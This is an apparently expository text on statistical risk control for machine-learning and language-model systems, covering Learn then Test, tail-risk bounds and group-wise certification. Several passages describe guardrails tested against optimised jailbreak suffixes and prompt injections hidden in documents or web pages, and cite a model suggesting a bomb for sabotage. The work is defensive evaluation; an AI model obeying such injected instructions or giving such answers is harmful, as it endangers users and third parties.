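Risk-controlling prediction sets, the predecessor of Learn then Test, also let a developer choose a threshold λ from the data. Bates and colleagues consider a predictor that returns a set of answers, which grows with λ, and a loss that never increases when the set grows, so the risk never increases with λ. They compute an ordinary upper bound on the risk for each λ, start from the largest sets, and shrink them as long as the bound stays below α.

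No correction is needed here either, because the true risk crosses α at only one point. A walk that goes too far must have passed that point, which requires the bound there to be too low. This happens with probability at most δ.

This is nearly the argument for fixed-sequence testing, and on a finite grid the two procedures step through the settings in the same way. Bates and colleagues relied on the risk being monotone, and wrote that without monotonicity they would need a bound valid for all settings at once. Learn then Test shows that neither is needed if the grid and the order are fixed in advance. It also handles several thresholds together, and settings such as prompts that have no natural order.

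The difference matters because many useful risks are not monotone. If a classifier labels the objects in a photograph, the risk might be the share of its labels that are wrong. Adding a label raises this share if the label is wrong and lowers it if the label is right. The failure rate among answered prompts can also rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, because a stricter threshold removes both good and bad answers.

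The other alternative is a uniform bound, an upper bound on R(λ) that holds for every λ at once with probability 1 − δ, even when there are infinitely many thresholds. The developer can then keep any setting whose bound is below α. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a carefully optimised uniform bound, but for the share of wrong labels it stayed very conservative until the sample reached about 100,000 cases. In a simulation with 5,000 cases, 1,000 thresholds and a 20% limit, Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing both certified thresholds, while the uniform bound certified none. They attribute this to the bound having to be accurate even at settings that nobody would use, which makes the problem harder than necessary.

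### The original experiments

In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues labelled photographs from MS COCO, a collection with 80 kinds of object. They wanted at most 20% of the labels on a photograph to be wrong on average, with 90% confidence (α = 0.2, δ = 0.1). They tested 1,001 thresholds on 4,000 photographs, checked the result on 1,000 others, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Across their experiments, fixed-sequence testing allowed noticeably less cautious thresholds than Bonferroni. With a 50% limit on the same photographs, for example, the median photograph got six labels with fixed-sequence testing and five with Bonferroni.

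A second experiment limited two risks at once on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The system first checks whether an image belongs to the collection, and may wrongly reject at most 5% of those that do. For each image it accepts, it returns a set of possible classes, which may omit the true class at most 1% of the time. Each step has its own threshold, and the grid contains about a million pairs of thresholds. The p-value for a pair is the larger of the p-values for its two risks.

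Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits, each with 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for checking. With δ = 10%, graphical testing exceeded a limit in about 10% of the splits, as intended. Bonferroni usually errs much less often than δ allows, so it misses settings that a less conservative test could certify at the same δ.

### Two uses on language models

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, certify a system in which a second model, the guardrail, checks each claim in a model's answer as soon as the claim is written. A threshold controls how readily the system deletes a claim that looks too risky and tries again. They test the thresholds with a form of Learn then Test that uses Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values and divides δ among the thresholds.

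The experiments tested two Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text that an attack algorithm had optimised to defeat the models' refusals. With a 10% limit, the average measured risk stayed below the limit for every threshold shown, and it fell as the system deleted claims more readily. Checking claims took about 7 seconds per request, while writing ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40.

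The certificate is weaker than those results suggest. *C-SafeGen* measures risk by the guardrail's estimate that an answer is unsafe, and in the formal framework the same guardrail determines which claims are deleted. A harmful answer that the guardrail classifies as safe is therefore neither deleted nor counted. *C-SafeGen* acknowledges that the guarantee depends heavily on the quality of the classifier. It doesn't give the number of calibration prompts, so a reader can't recompute the bounds. Its proof also treats the tests as independent although they share calibration data, but this error is harmless because the Bonferroni argument doesn't need independence.

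*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circularity because the labels in its datasets, not the guardrail, determine which inputs count as attacks. The guardrail is a general-purpose language model with a system prompt that tells it to block or allow each input. Many commercial models return no confidence score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can only rewrite the prompt. The risk is the share of attacks the guardrail lets through. Among certified prompts, the developer wants the one that allows the most harmless inputs.

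In the simpler of two methods, an automatic optimiser writes 20 prompts using only training data. Learn then Test uses separate attacks to decide which prompts to certify, with a Bonferroni correction that tests each prompt at a level of 0.5% when δ = 10%. The experiments covered 12 combinations of two judge models, two prompt-injection datasets and three limits on the share of missed attacks (10%, 20% and 30%). Whenever a prompt was certified, its share of missed attacks on the held-out test set was within the limit. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a 10% limit, the certified prompt missed 6% of the attacks in BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in documents, and allowed 84% of harmless inputs. A prompt from GEPA, an optimiser that aims only at average performance, allowed 90% of harmless inputs but missed 33% of attacks.

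The method certified nothing in 4 of the 12 combinations. Two of these involved the smaller dataset, Deepset, which had 149 attacks for certification. To pass a 10% limit there, a prompt can miss at most 5 attacks (3.4%), compared with 9 if it were the only candidate. The other two involved BIPIA, which had 903 attacks. There, a prompt can miss about 67 (7.4%) and still pass the 10% limit. With that much data, the more likely explanation is that none of the 20 prompts was safe enough.

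A second method, CRISP, is meant to fix this by rewriting prompts in response to earlier certification results. Ordinary Learn then Test doesn't allow that, because the list of candidates then depends on the test sample. CRISP therefore limits the information it returns to the search. It first computes a bound from the training data and rejects any prompt that fails there. If a prompt passes, CRISP checks the training bound against the protected attacks. If this check succeeds, CRISP reports only the success. If it fails, CRISP returns a rounded estimate and uses up part of a limited allowance. The search ends when the allowance is gone.

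CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 combinations. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of BIPIA. It certified a prompt in 49 splits with a 20% limit and in all 50 with a 30% limit, and the missed-attack rate on test data was always within the limit. The average rates were 9% and 15%, so the method is much stricter than the limits require. This can block many harmless inputs. In the GPT-4o mini example with the 10% limit, CRISP's prompt missed only 2% of attacks but allowed 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 84% for the simpler method. A sensible developer would try the fixed list first, and use CRISP with fresh certification data if the list fails.

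### When no setting passes

If no p-value is small enough, Learn then Test returns an empty set. The guarantee still holds because no setting has been falsely certified. The user can then fall back on a safe default, if one exists. Syed and Yasaei's software silences no alarms in that case. In their memory experiment, Kang, Yun and colleagues went back to storing everything when the first setting for one method degraded 135 of 1,300 requests. A chatbot developer may have no safe default other than delaying the release.

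An empty set can result from too few test cases as well as from unsafe settings. Syed and Yasaei distinguish the two by comparing the observed failure rate with the limit. If the observed rate is below the limit but the bound is above it, more test cases may be enough. They estimated that certifying their 885 policies at the 5% limit in every run would take about 4,000 alarms, compared with the 1,555 they had. If the observed rate is above the limit, more cases will probably just confirm the problem, and the developer needs a better system.

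Refusing more often can help, but there is a minimum that no choice of threshold can avoid. Suppose a system fails on a fraction μ of all inputs, with μ above α, and the developer wants a failure rate of at most α among the inputs it answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that the system must decline at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all inputs. If it answers a fraction p, failures among the answers contribute at most αp to μ and the declined inputs contribute at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + 1 − p, and rearranging gives the formula. For a model with a 24% error rate at finding names in text and a 10% limit, the minimum is 15.6%. Even this requires a score that picks out the errors perfectly. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and strict limit, Kotte could certify only 80 with the best of three bounds.

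Raising α slightly or adding a few settings after a failed attempt, then testing again on the same sample, brings back the original problem, because the developer is now choosing the claim after seeing the data. The developer can avoid this by using fresh test cases or by reporting the Bonferroni bounds themselves. The N upper bounds, each at confidence 1 − δ/N, all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever α was. In the five-threshold example, the Bonferroni bound for C is 1.1%. C therefore misses the 1% limit, but the developer can still report that its failure rate is at most 1.1% and let a regulator decide whether that is good enough.

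## How can the worst outcomes be bounded, not only the average?

When graders score answers on a scale, a limit on the average loss can still allow rare but severe harm. Suppose a chatbot's losses on ten answers, from best to worst, are

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.

The mean is only 0.2, although one answer in ten is fully harmful.

Finance has measures that focus on the worst losses. One is the value-at-risk (VaR), or β-quantile, which is the smallest loss x such that at least a fraction β of cases have a loss of x or less. If the ten losses are the whole distribution, the 80% quantile is 0.2 and the 90% quantile is 0.6. A quantile doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are, so the 90% quantile would still be 0.6 if the worst loss fell from 1 to 0.6.

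CVaR, the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, does take those losses into account. Over the worst 20% it is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8, and over the worst 10% it is 1. If the fraction includes only part of a case, only that part counts, so CVaR over the worst 15% is (0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6)/0.15, or about 0.87.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, treat all of these as weighted averages of quantiles:

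R_ψ = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) Q(p) dp,

where Q(p) is the p-quantile and the weights ψ(p) are never negative and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean, all the weight on one level gives VaR, and equal weights on the top levels alone give CVaR. A developer who isn't sure where the outliers begin can average the quantiles over a range. From 70% to 90%, this gives (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4.

### A band under the distribution function

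Quantile risk control bounds all these measures from a single test sample. Let F(x) be the share of all cases with a loss of x or less. Testers can see this share only in their sample, where it may be higher than F(x) and make the system look safer than it is. They proceed in three steps.

1. They compute a lower limit G(x) for every x, such that F(x) ≥ G(x) for all x at once with probability at least 1 − δ.
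2. They read the quantiles off G. If F lies on or above G everywhere, F reaches any level p at a loss no larger than G does, so each quantile of G is at least as large as the true one.
3. They multiply these quantiles by the weights and integrate.

If the band G holds, all the bounds hold, so testers don't need to correct for the number of measures, and an auditor can ask for a different measure after seeing the results. Testers who compare several settings do need to divide δ among them.

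The simplest band comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which subtracts the same amount from the sample share everywhere:

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The band has the same margin as Hoeffding's bound, which is 5.0 percentage points with 600 cases and 95% confidence. Every test case has a loss no greater than the largest observed loss, but the band guarantees this for only about 95% of all cases. The other 5% could all have the maximum possible loss of 1, so the bound on CVaR over the worst 5% is practically 1, even if every test answer was perfect.

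A constant margin is wider than necessary in the tail. The value of F at the i-th smallest of n losses is distributed like the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, or tends to be larger if losses can be tied. That i-th smallest number follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, which varies much less when i is near 1 or n than when it is in the middle. At the largest of 600 losses, F has at most a 5% chance of being below 99.5%.

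The Berk–Jones band uses this fact by setting a separate limit at every sorted loss. Each limit has the same small error level, chosen so that all the limits hold together with probability 1 − δ. For 600 cases, that level must lie between δ/600 and δ, so the band allows for between 0.5% and 1.6% of cases to exceed the largest observed loss, compared with 5% for DKW. Snell and colleagues also truncate the band by dropping the limits at low losses, which don't affect CVaR, so that the remaining limits can be slightly tighter.

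### Why tail bounds are loose

Take one of the chatbot's languages with no failures, and suppose that graders scored its 600 answers between 0 and 1 and gave none more than 0.1. If the testers planned to use only the largest loss, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.498% of all answers are worse than 0.1. They know nothing about how much worse, so they have to assume a loss of 1. The bound on CVaR over the worst 5% is then

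(0.498 × 1 + 4.502 × 0.1)/5 = 0.19,

and about half of it comes from answers that nobody has seen. Over the worst 1% the bound is 0.55, and over the worst 0.5% it is nearly 1. The test should contain about three answers from the worst 0.5%, which is too few to show how bad that part of the distribution is.

Bounding the average loss over the worst 5%, like bounding the overall mean, requires a known maximum loss. If the scale went up to 10, the same test would give a bound of 1.09. Quantile bounds don't need a maximum. The 99.5% quantile is at most 0.1 here whatever the maximum, because it doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are. Harms measured in money or injuries have no natural maximum. A developer can impose one, but then the bound doesn't count any damage above it.

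### Image labels and emotions

Snell and colleagues tested the method on MS COCO, the photograph collection from the Learn then Test experiments. The loss combined missed labels and wrong labels. In each of 1,000 trials, they chose among 500 thresholds at 95% confidence using 500 photographs, then measured the result on 1,500 others. The constant-margin band below is an exact version of DKW.

| Measure | Constant-margin band | Berk–Jones band | Tightest bound | Measured loss |
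|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.142 | 0.088 | 0.055 (betting) | 0.048 |
| 90% quantile | 0.287 | 0.179 | 0.166 (one sorted loss) | 0.132 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.971 | 0.453 | 0.419 (truncated Berk–Jones) | 0.207 |

The measured losses are for the thresholds that the tightest bounds selected. The tightest bound on the mean was about 15% above the measured loss, while the tightest bound on CVaR was twice the measured loss.

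The figure of 0.971 is high because the formula for ε divides 5% among 500 thresholds. Each threshold gets 0.01%, which makes the margin 9.6 percentage points, so the bound assigns the maximum loss to nearly all of the worst tenth. Even the truncated Berk–Jones band allows for at least 1.8% of cases above the largest observed loss, and these alone add 0.18 to the bound.

Covering every measure at once can also make the bound on any one measure looser than necessary. In a test on Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels and one fixed threshold, the truncated band failed in 4.1% of trials, close to the permitted 5%, but its bound on the average of the 60% to 90% quantiles failed in only 0.3%. A developer who cares only about a single quantile or the mean should use a bound made for that measure.

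The choice of measure can change which setting looks best. On the Reddit comments, choosing the threshold by CVaR instead of the mean lowered the guaranteed CVaR from 0.70 to 0.57 but raised the guaranteed mean from 0.15 to 0.24.

### Choosing prompts by their tail

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) apply these bounds to system prompts in *Prompt Risk Control*. They certify the prompts whose tail risk is within a limit and then pick the most helpful of those, as in Learn then Test.

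A chatbot experiment compared 20 prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on 3,500 user requests. Automatic models scored each answer for toxicity and helpfulness. The rule required 95% confidence that the 92.5% quantile of toxicity was at most 0.05.

The prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke the limit on held-out requests, but the certified prompt met it. At the 92.5% quantile, the model with the first prompt answered a request about sabotaging a roller coaster by suggesting putting a bomb in it. With the certified prompt, the model refused the same request. Both prompts ask for a friendly, informative chatbot, so a developer could hardly have predicted this difference by reading them.

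This guarantee is weak for a safety rule because it allows 7.5% of answers to be arbitrarily toxic. A CVaR limit would count those answers, but the bound would be looser. The guarantee also applies to the toxicity classifier's scores, and politely worded dangerous instructions might get a low score.

### Filtering answers with a cheap score

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap between automatic scores and human judgement. The system generates several candidate answers to each prompt and keeps those with an automatic toxicity score below a threshold λ. On a calibration sample, people rate all the candidates, and the loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the answers kept. This loss never falls as λ rises, so the developer can start from the strictest threshold and relax it while an upper bound on CVaR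 stays within the limit. The guarantee holds even if the automatic score is poor, but the system then has to generate more answers before one passes.

Their preferred bound takes the CVaR of the sample and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error. The theorem for this bound is asymptotic, although they describe their guarantees as finite-sample in the introduction. The theorem shows that the probability of staying within the limit is at least 1 − δ as the sample size goes to infinity, but gives no guarantee for any particular sample size. Like the normal approximation for failure rates, the bound is zero whenever every loss in the sample is zero. The two alternatives they take from Snell and colleagues, based on DKW and Berk–Jones, are valid in finite samples.

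They tested all three on 10,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, with up to 32 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for checking. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a version of it retrained on biased data as the cheap score.

All three methods kept the average measured CVaR over the worst 50%, 25% and 10% within the set limits, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. The asymptotic bound came closest to the limit and needed the fewest answers per prompt, and its advantage grew as the tail got smaller. But 15 runs each for the asymptotic and DKW bounds and three for Berk–Jones are too few to check an error level of 5%.

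### Two tighter bounds from 2026

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, aim for a bound that is both tight and valid in finite samples. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and the losses from a future batch of m cases will fall into these bins. Before any data are drawn, every possible list of bin counts is equally likely, with probability m!n!/(m + n)!. For each list, the method moves every future loss up to the top of its bin and computes the risk of the batch. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these risks.

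The proof bounds the CVaR measured on the next m cases, with the probability taken over both the calibration sample and that batch. A release rule needs a bound on the CVaR of all future cases, which the proof doesn't provide.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the lists of counts as equally likely given the calibration losses. They are equally likely only on average over calibration samples. The difference doesn't matter for a single quantile, but it does for the mean or CVaR. For example, suppose there are two calibration losses and two future losses, all uniform between 0 and 1. For the mean of the future losses, the proof requires a certain probability to be at least 50%, but it is about 40%. The bound may still be valid, because moving each loss up leaves some slack.

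In experiments with 200 calibration cases, a limit of 0.4 on CVaR over the worst 20%, and a confidence level of 90%, the bound held in 93% to 96% of 1,000 trials on three tasks. On MS COCO, the measured CVaR differed from the limit by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.33 for truncated Berk–Jones, and the sets of labels were half as large.

The asymptotic bound from Chen and colleagues held in only 84% of the same trials, and Shi and colleagues conclude that it fails with small samples. Most of that shortfall probably arises because they checked each bound against a batch of 500 cases, which has its own sampling error. By a normal approximation, even an exact 90% bound on the true CVaR would exceed the CVaR of such a batch only about 86% of the time.

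*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers "spectral" risk measures, which give worse quantiles of the loss at least as much weight as better ones. It uses the Bayesian approach of Snell and Griffiths's *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025). The quantile levels of the sorted calibration losses are unknown, but over repeated samples they behave like sorted uniform random numbers. The software draws 5,000 sets of such levels and computes an upper value for the risk from each. It accepts a setting if a Clopper–Pearson test confirms that at least 95% of these values are within the limit.

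Esfeh and colleagues describe the guarantee as finite-sample and distribution-free, but their theorem does not establish this for the software. The theorem assumes draws that use the true levels of the observed losses, which nobody can compute without knowing the loss distribution. The software instead draws levels independently of the data. The supplement to *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* treats this substitution as a numerical approximation, but the proof needs every upper value to be at least the true risk, which can fail with simulated levels. The theorem's probability, 99.9% in the main experiments, is also taken over the simulation draws, while δ concerns the draw of test cases.

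A Bayesian interpretation is easier to defend. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the underlying approach as controlling the risk at a stated credibility, given the observed calibration losses. This guarantee differs from a limit on the share of unlucky test samples. In tests on MS COCO with 1,000 calibration photographs, the method exceeded the limit in at most about 2% of trials, so it may work well in practice. The Berk–Jones band is still the safer choice for a hard release limit, because its guarantee is proven for the true CVaR at any sample size.

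### Pass/fail scores

Bounds on CVaR or quantiles add nothing to a bound on the failure rate when the score is only pass or fail, because every failure then has the same loss of 1. If the failure rate R is at most t, the worst fraction t of cases contains all the failures, and CVaR is R/t. If R is larger than t, CVaR is 1. A limit c below 1 on CVaR is therefore the same as a limit of c × t on the failure rate. For the chatbot's six failures in 6,000, the upper bound of 0.197% on R becomes a bound of 0.197 on CVaR over the worst 1%. R also determines the 99% quantile, which is 0 if R is at most 1% and 1 otherwise.

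A tail measure can therefore look more protective than it is. In a regression experiment, Esfeh and colleagues put 95% of the weight on the mean loss and 5% on CVaR over the worst tenth, and limited the weighted sum to 10%. The loss was pass/fail, recording only whether an interval missed the true value. For a miss rate R of up to 10%, the measure equals 0.95R + 0.05 × 10R = 1.45R, so the limit only requires R to be at most 6.9%. Developers who want to control severity have to use a loss that grades how bad each failure is.

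### Bounds on unequal treatment

CVaR can also be interpreted as a measure of fairness. Snell and colleagues note that it gives the worst average loss for subgroups of a particular size, so CVaR over the worst tenth of cases is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up a tenth of cases.

Other measures describe how unevenly the loss is spread. The Lorenz curve ranks cases from lowest to highest loss and plots the share of the total loss that each bottom fraction accounts for. In the list of ten losses, the lowest 80% account for 20% of the total. The Gini coefficient is the area between this curve and the straight line of perfect equality, divided by the area under that line. It is 0 if every case has the same loss and approaches 1 if a tiny fraction of cases accounts for all of it. For the ten losses it is 0.73.

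Bounding the Gini coefficient requires lower as well as upper limits on the quantiles, because raising the low losses makes the distribution look more equal. Zollo and colleagues derive the lower limits from the upper ones. The same limits also bound the gap between two groups. For example, the median loss for men can exceed the median for women by at most the upper limit for men minus the lower limit for women.

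Zollo and colleagues tested a Gini limit of 0.33 on summaries of patients' medical questions, using 500 questions and the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model. The loss measured how much each summary differed from a reference summary. The certified prompt spread the loss more evenly than the prompt with the best average score, but its summaries were somewhat worse on average.

That trade-off can produce very bad results, because a Gini limit doesn't restrict the size of the losses. A system with the maximum loss on every case has a Gini coefficient of 0. For pass/fail scores the coefficient is 1 − R, so a chatbot that fails on half its prompts scores 0.5, which counts as far more equal than the 0.999 of one that fails on 0.1% of them. A limit on the gap between two groups has the same flaw, since the gap is zero when the system serves both equally badly.

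## How is the worst of several named groups certified?

The chatbot's release rule sets a 1% limit on the failure rate in each of ten languages. The developer can claim that every language is within the limit while testing each one at the full 5% error level. A correction is needed only to claim that all ten languages' bounds are correct, because each bound is another chance of a mistake. The developer can make this correction by, for example, dividing the 5% error level by ten.

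### Every group is within the limit

Suppose the testers compute an ordinary 95% upper bound for each language, and the developer releases the chatbot only if all ten bounds are at most 1%. One language, call it w, has the highest true failure rate. Nobody knows which language it is, but the system is frozen, so w is fixed before testing starts. If w's true rate is above 1%, its bound has at most a 5% chance of being 1% or lower. The probability of release is therefore also at most 5%, since release requires that bound and the other nine to be at most 1%.

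The argument also gives a bound on the worst rate. The largest of the ten bounds is at least as large as w's bound, which is at least w's true rate with probability 95% or more. Writing R_g for the failure rate of group g and U_g for its bound,

P(max R_g ≤ max U_g) ≥ 1 − δ,

where each maximum runs over all the groups.

Learn then Test contains the same rule in terms of p-values. When a setting must keep several risks within their limits, Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each limit and prove that the largest is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that at least one limit is broken. Each group's failure rate can be one of these risks. Drug trials raise the same issue. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on trials with multiple endpoints lists "co-primary" endpoints, where a drug must succeed on every measure, among the cases where the error rate is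 not inflated or no statistical adjustment is needed.

### Ten bounds that hold at once

A developer may want to publish a bound for each language, or release the chatbot only in the languages that pass. The argument about w doesn't cover either plan. If each of ten independent bounds is too low 5% of the time, at least one is too low in 40% of tests.

The Bonferroni correction works for groups as it does for settings. With K groups, the testers compute each bound at confidence 1 − δ/K, and all K bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten languages, each bound needs 99.5% confidence. (The testers drew a separate sample in each language, so they could use 0.512% per language instead of 0.5%, which makes almost no difference.)

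The chatbot's results on 600 prompts per language are below. Each p-value is for the hypothesis that the language's failure rate is over the 1% limit.

| Failures | Languages | p-value | 95% bound | 99.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.24% | 0.50% | 0.88% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.70% | 0.79% | 1.23% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.11% | 1.05% | 1.54% |

The 95% bounds are appropriate for a release in all ten languages. They allow one failure per language, so nine languages pass. The other language has two failures and a bound of 1.05%, so the developer must refuse the release. The developer can still state with 95% confidence that no language has a failure rate above 1.05%.

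If the developer releases in only some languages, the 99.5% bounds apply, and only the five languages with no failures pass. Dropping the language with two failures and releasing in the other nine would mean choosing the claim after seeing the test results. If all ten languages had a true failure rate just above 1%, each would pass the 95% test about 1.7% of the time, and the developer would wrongly release in at least one language about 16% of the time.

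Holm's method doesn't certify any more languages here. Once five have passed, it tests the remaining five at 5%/5 = 1%, and their smallest p-value is 1.70%. Fixed-sequence testing could certify all nine, but only if the developer had decided before seeing any results to test the language with two failures last.

### Choosing a setting for all groups

Not having to correct for groups matters most when the developer also chooses a setting. Testing five refusal thresholds in ten languages takes 50 tests, and a Bonferroni correction for all 50 would require p-values of at most 0.1%. Even 600 prompts with no failures give a p-value of 0.24%, so no threshold could pass.

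But the developer needs only one threshold that is safe in every language. They can take the largest of the ten p-values for each threshold and correct for the five thresholds alone, which gives a level of 1%. A threshold then passes if no language has a failure. If the developer tests the thresholds in a fixed order, the level is 5% and a threshold passes if no language has more than one failure.

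This works only if all the languages share one threshold. If the developer uses the test sample to choose a separate threshold for each language, the worst language depends on those choices and is no longer fixed before testing. Each language then has its own chance of getting an unsafe threshold, so the developer has to divide δ among the languages.

A shared threshold has to be strict enough for the hardest group, which can greatly reduce the share of inputs accepted. Zhou and Wang certified a threshold for detecting AI-generated images at a limit of 20%, using pooled images from all their generators. The error rate among accepted images was at most 2% for two generators and between 23% and 30% for two others. In a simulation with a 10% limit, they instead certified a threshold for each group and used the strictest one everywhere. The share of inputs accepted fell from 62% to 2%, partly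 because each group had only 200 calibration cases.

### How many cases each group should get

The release depends on the largest bound, which often comes from the group with the fewest cases. Suppose the testers had drawn their 6,000 prompts from real traffic, and one language supplied 1% of it. They would have about 60 prompts in that language, and even with no failures the 95% bound would be 4.9%. Certifying a 1% limit takes at least 299 cases with no failures, so they would need about 30,000 prompts in all. A language with half the traffic would have 3,000 of the original 6,000 prompts, and with no failures its bound would be 0.1%, far below the limit.

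Equal samples avoid this waste. If the developer expects one language to have more failures, they can plan a larger sample for it. Whatever the sample sizes, the test prompts in each language must be a random sample of the prompts its speakers send.

Equal samples don't represent real traffic, but that affects only the overall failure rate. This rate is an average of the ten languages' rates, weighted by traffic, so it can't exceed the worst language's rate. The bound of 1.05% on the worst language therefore also covers the overall rate, whatever the traffic mix.

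### Overlapping and nested groups

The groups may overlap, so a Swahili question about medicine can count towards Swahili, medicine and Swahili medicine. The worst group is fixed whether or not it shares prompts with others, and the Bonferroni argument holds however the results are related. But the testers have to check what each sample represents. If they drew equal numbers of prompts in each language, their medical prompts don't have the language mix of real medical traffic, and the bound for medicine applies to the mix in the test.

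When small groups make up a larger one, certifying all the small groups certifies the larger group too, because its rate is an average of theirs. Certifying the larger group doesn't certify each small one, so the developer would like to test the smallest groups. But the smallest groups have few test cases each. Splitting each language into five topics gives 50 groups of 120 prompts, and the 95% upper bound for a group with no failures is 2.5%. Certifying a 1% limit for every group would take at least 14,950 prompts in total.

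In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let small groups fall back on larger ones. Their system answers a multiple-choice question or abstains, depending on the model's confidence in its chosen option. They arrange the questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and three levels of difficulty within each subject.

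Salem and colleagues give each group its own confidence threshold and divide δ equally among the groups. A question starts in the smallest certified group it belongs to. If it doesn't meet the threshold there, it moves up to the next group, and the system abstains if the question meets no group's threshold. A larger group therefore handles only the questions its subgroups left unanswered, so its threshold is calibrated on those questions.

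They tested three models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions from standardised tests. The limit was a 10% error rate among answered questions, with 95% confidence. The table compares their method with a single threshold over 500 random splits of the data. "Over the limit" refers to the overall error rate among answered questions in the test half.

| Model | Single threshold: over the limit | Single threshold: answered | Hierarchy: over the limit | Hierarchy: answered |
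|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0% | 84.9% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 69.5% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.4% | 29.4% | 3.0% | 8.4% |

The results by group were much worse than these overall rates. With the single threshold, the worst difficulty group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix of questions.

Most of the improvement comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues made a single threshold strict enough that it answered only as many questions as the hierarchy, the worst group exceeded the limit in 1.0% to 2.4% of splits with either method. They point out that nobody could set this threshold without first running the hierarchy. But a developer could certify a shared threshold directly by taking the largest p-value over the groups, without dividing δ among them.

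On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of questions wrong, and the hierarchy answered essentially none. With Llama, it answered about 2.7%, and the worst group still exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points.

### Does the proof cover the search for a threshold?

For each group, Salem and colleagues try 100 thresholds and keep the most permissive one whose Clopper–Pearson bound is within the limit. They divide δ among the groups but not among the thresholds. Their proof applies the bound to the chosen threshold as if they had fixed it in advance. The error rate among answered questions can fall as the threshold loosens; if it could only rise, this step would be harmless.

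A small example shows that the stated guarantee can fail. Suppose there is one group, a 10% limit and a 5% error level, and the confidence score is useless, so the true error rate is just above 10% at every threshold. A threshold that accepts 29 test questions passes if no answer is wrong, which has a probability of 4.7%. One that accepts 46 passes with at most one wrong answer, which has a probability of 4.8%. The probability that at least one of them passes is 7.2%, above the 5% error level. Adding a third threshold that accepts 61 questions and allows two errors raises this probability to 9.0%.

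The experiments don't show how much this matters in practice. Salem and colleagues chose the single threshold by the same kind of search, and its error rate exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of splits. They attribute this to the small calibration sample, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. The uncorrected search may be partly responsible, and noise may be too, because each split measures the error rate on at most about 500 answered questions.

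The simplest correction is to divide each group's share of δ among its thresholds. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies this correction when choosing the most permissive certified threshold for a language model. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, also uses bounds that hold for every candidate at once.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division, but it can end at its first step if it starts from the strictest threshold, as with Syed and Yasaei's alarms. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, notes that starting at the first threshold that passes has no validity proof, because the start then depends on the data. Balaji instead uses training data to fix the thresholds and a starting point where enough cases should be available.

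The experiments used seven open models on school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. The limit was three quarters of the model's usual error rate. On average, the fixed sequence accepted 16% of the solutions, compared with 5% for a Bonferroni correction over up to 20 thresholds.

Even with a corrected search, the hierarchy can let a named group exceed the error limit, because the guarantee for a larger group covers only the average over all the leftover questions it answers. Suppose half of these questions come from an easy group with no errors and half from a hard group with an 18% error rate. The average is 9%, which is within the limit. But if the hard group has no certified threshold of its own, all its answers come from this fallback, and its error rate is nearly twice the limit. A developer who wants a strict limit for every named group has to abstain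 on such questions.

### Separate limits for the parts of a tool call

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, also search for a separate threshold in each group, but their proof does cover the search. They study AI agents that act through tool calls, such as a call that sends an email with a given recipient and body. Instructions hidden in a web page or document can change these values. Untrusted text may legitimately influence the body but should never determine the recipient.

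Rahman and colleagues group the fields of a call by role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced each field, and the system blocks the field if the score is above the threshold for its role. A role's violation rate is the fraction of *all* its fields that untrusted text changed against the user's intent and that the system allowed.

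Loosening the threshold can add violations but doesn't change the number of fields in the denominator, so the violation rate never falls. The search over thresholds therefore needs no correction, as with risk-controlling prediction sets, and the developer only has to divide δ among the roles. Loosening the threshold can lower the error rate among answered questions, however, because it also changes that rate's denominator.

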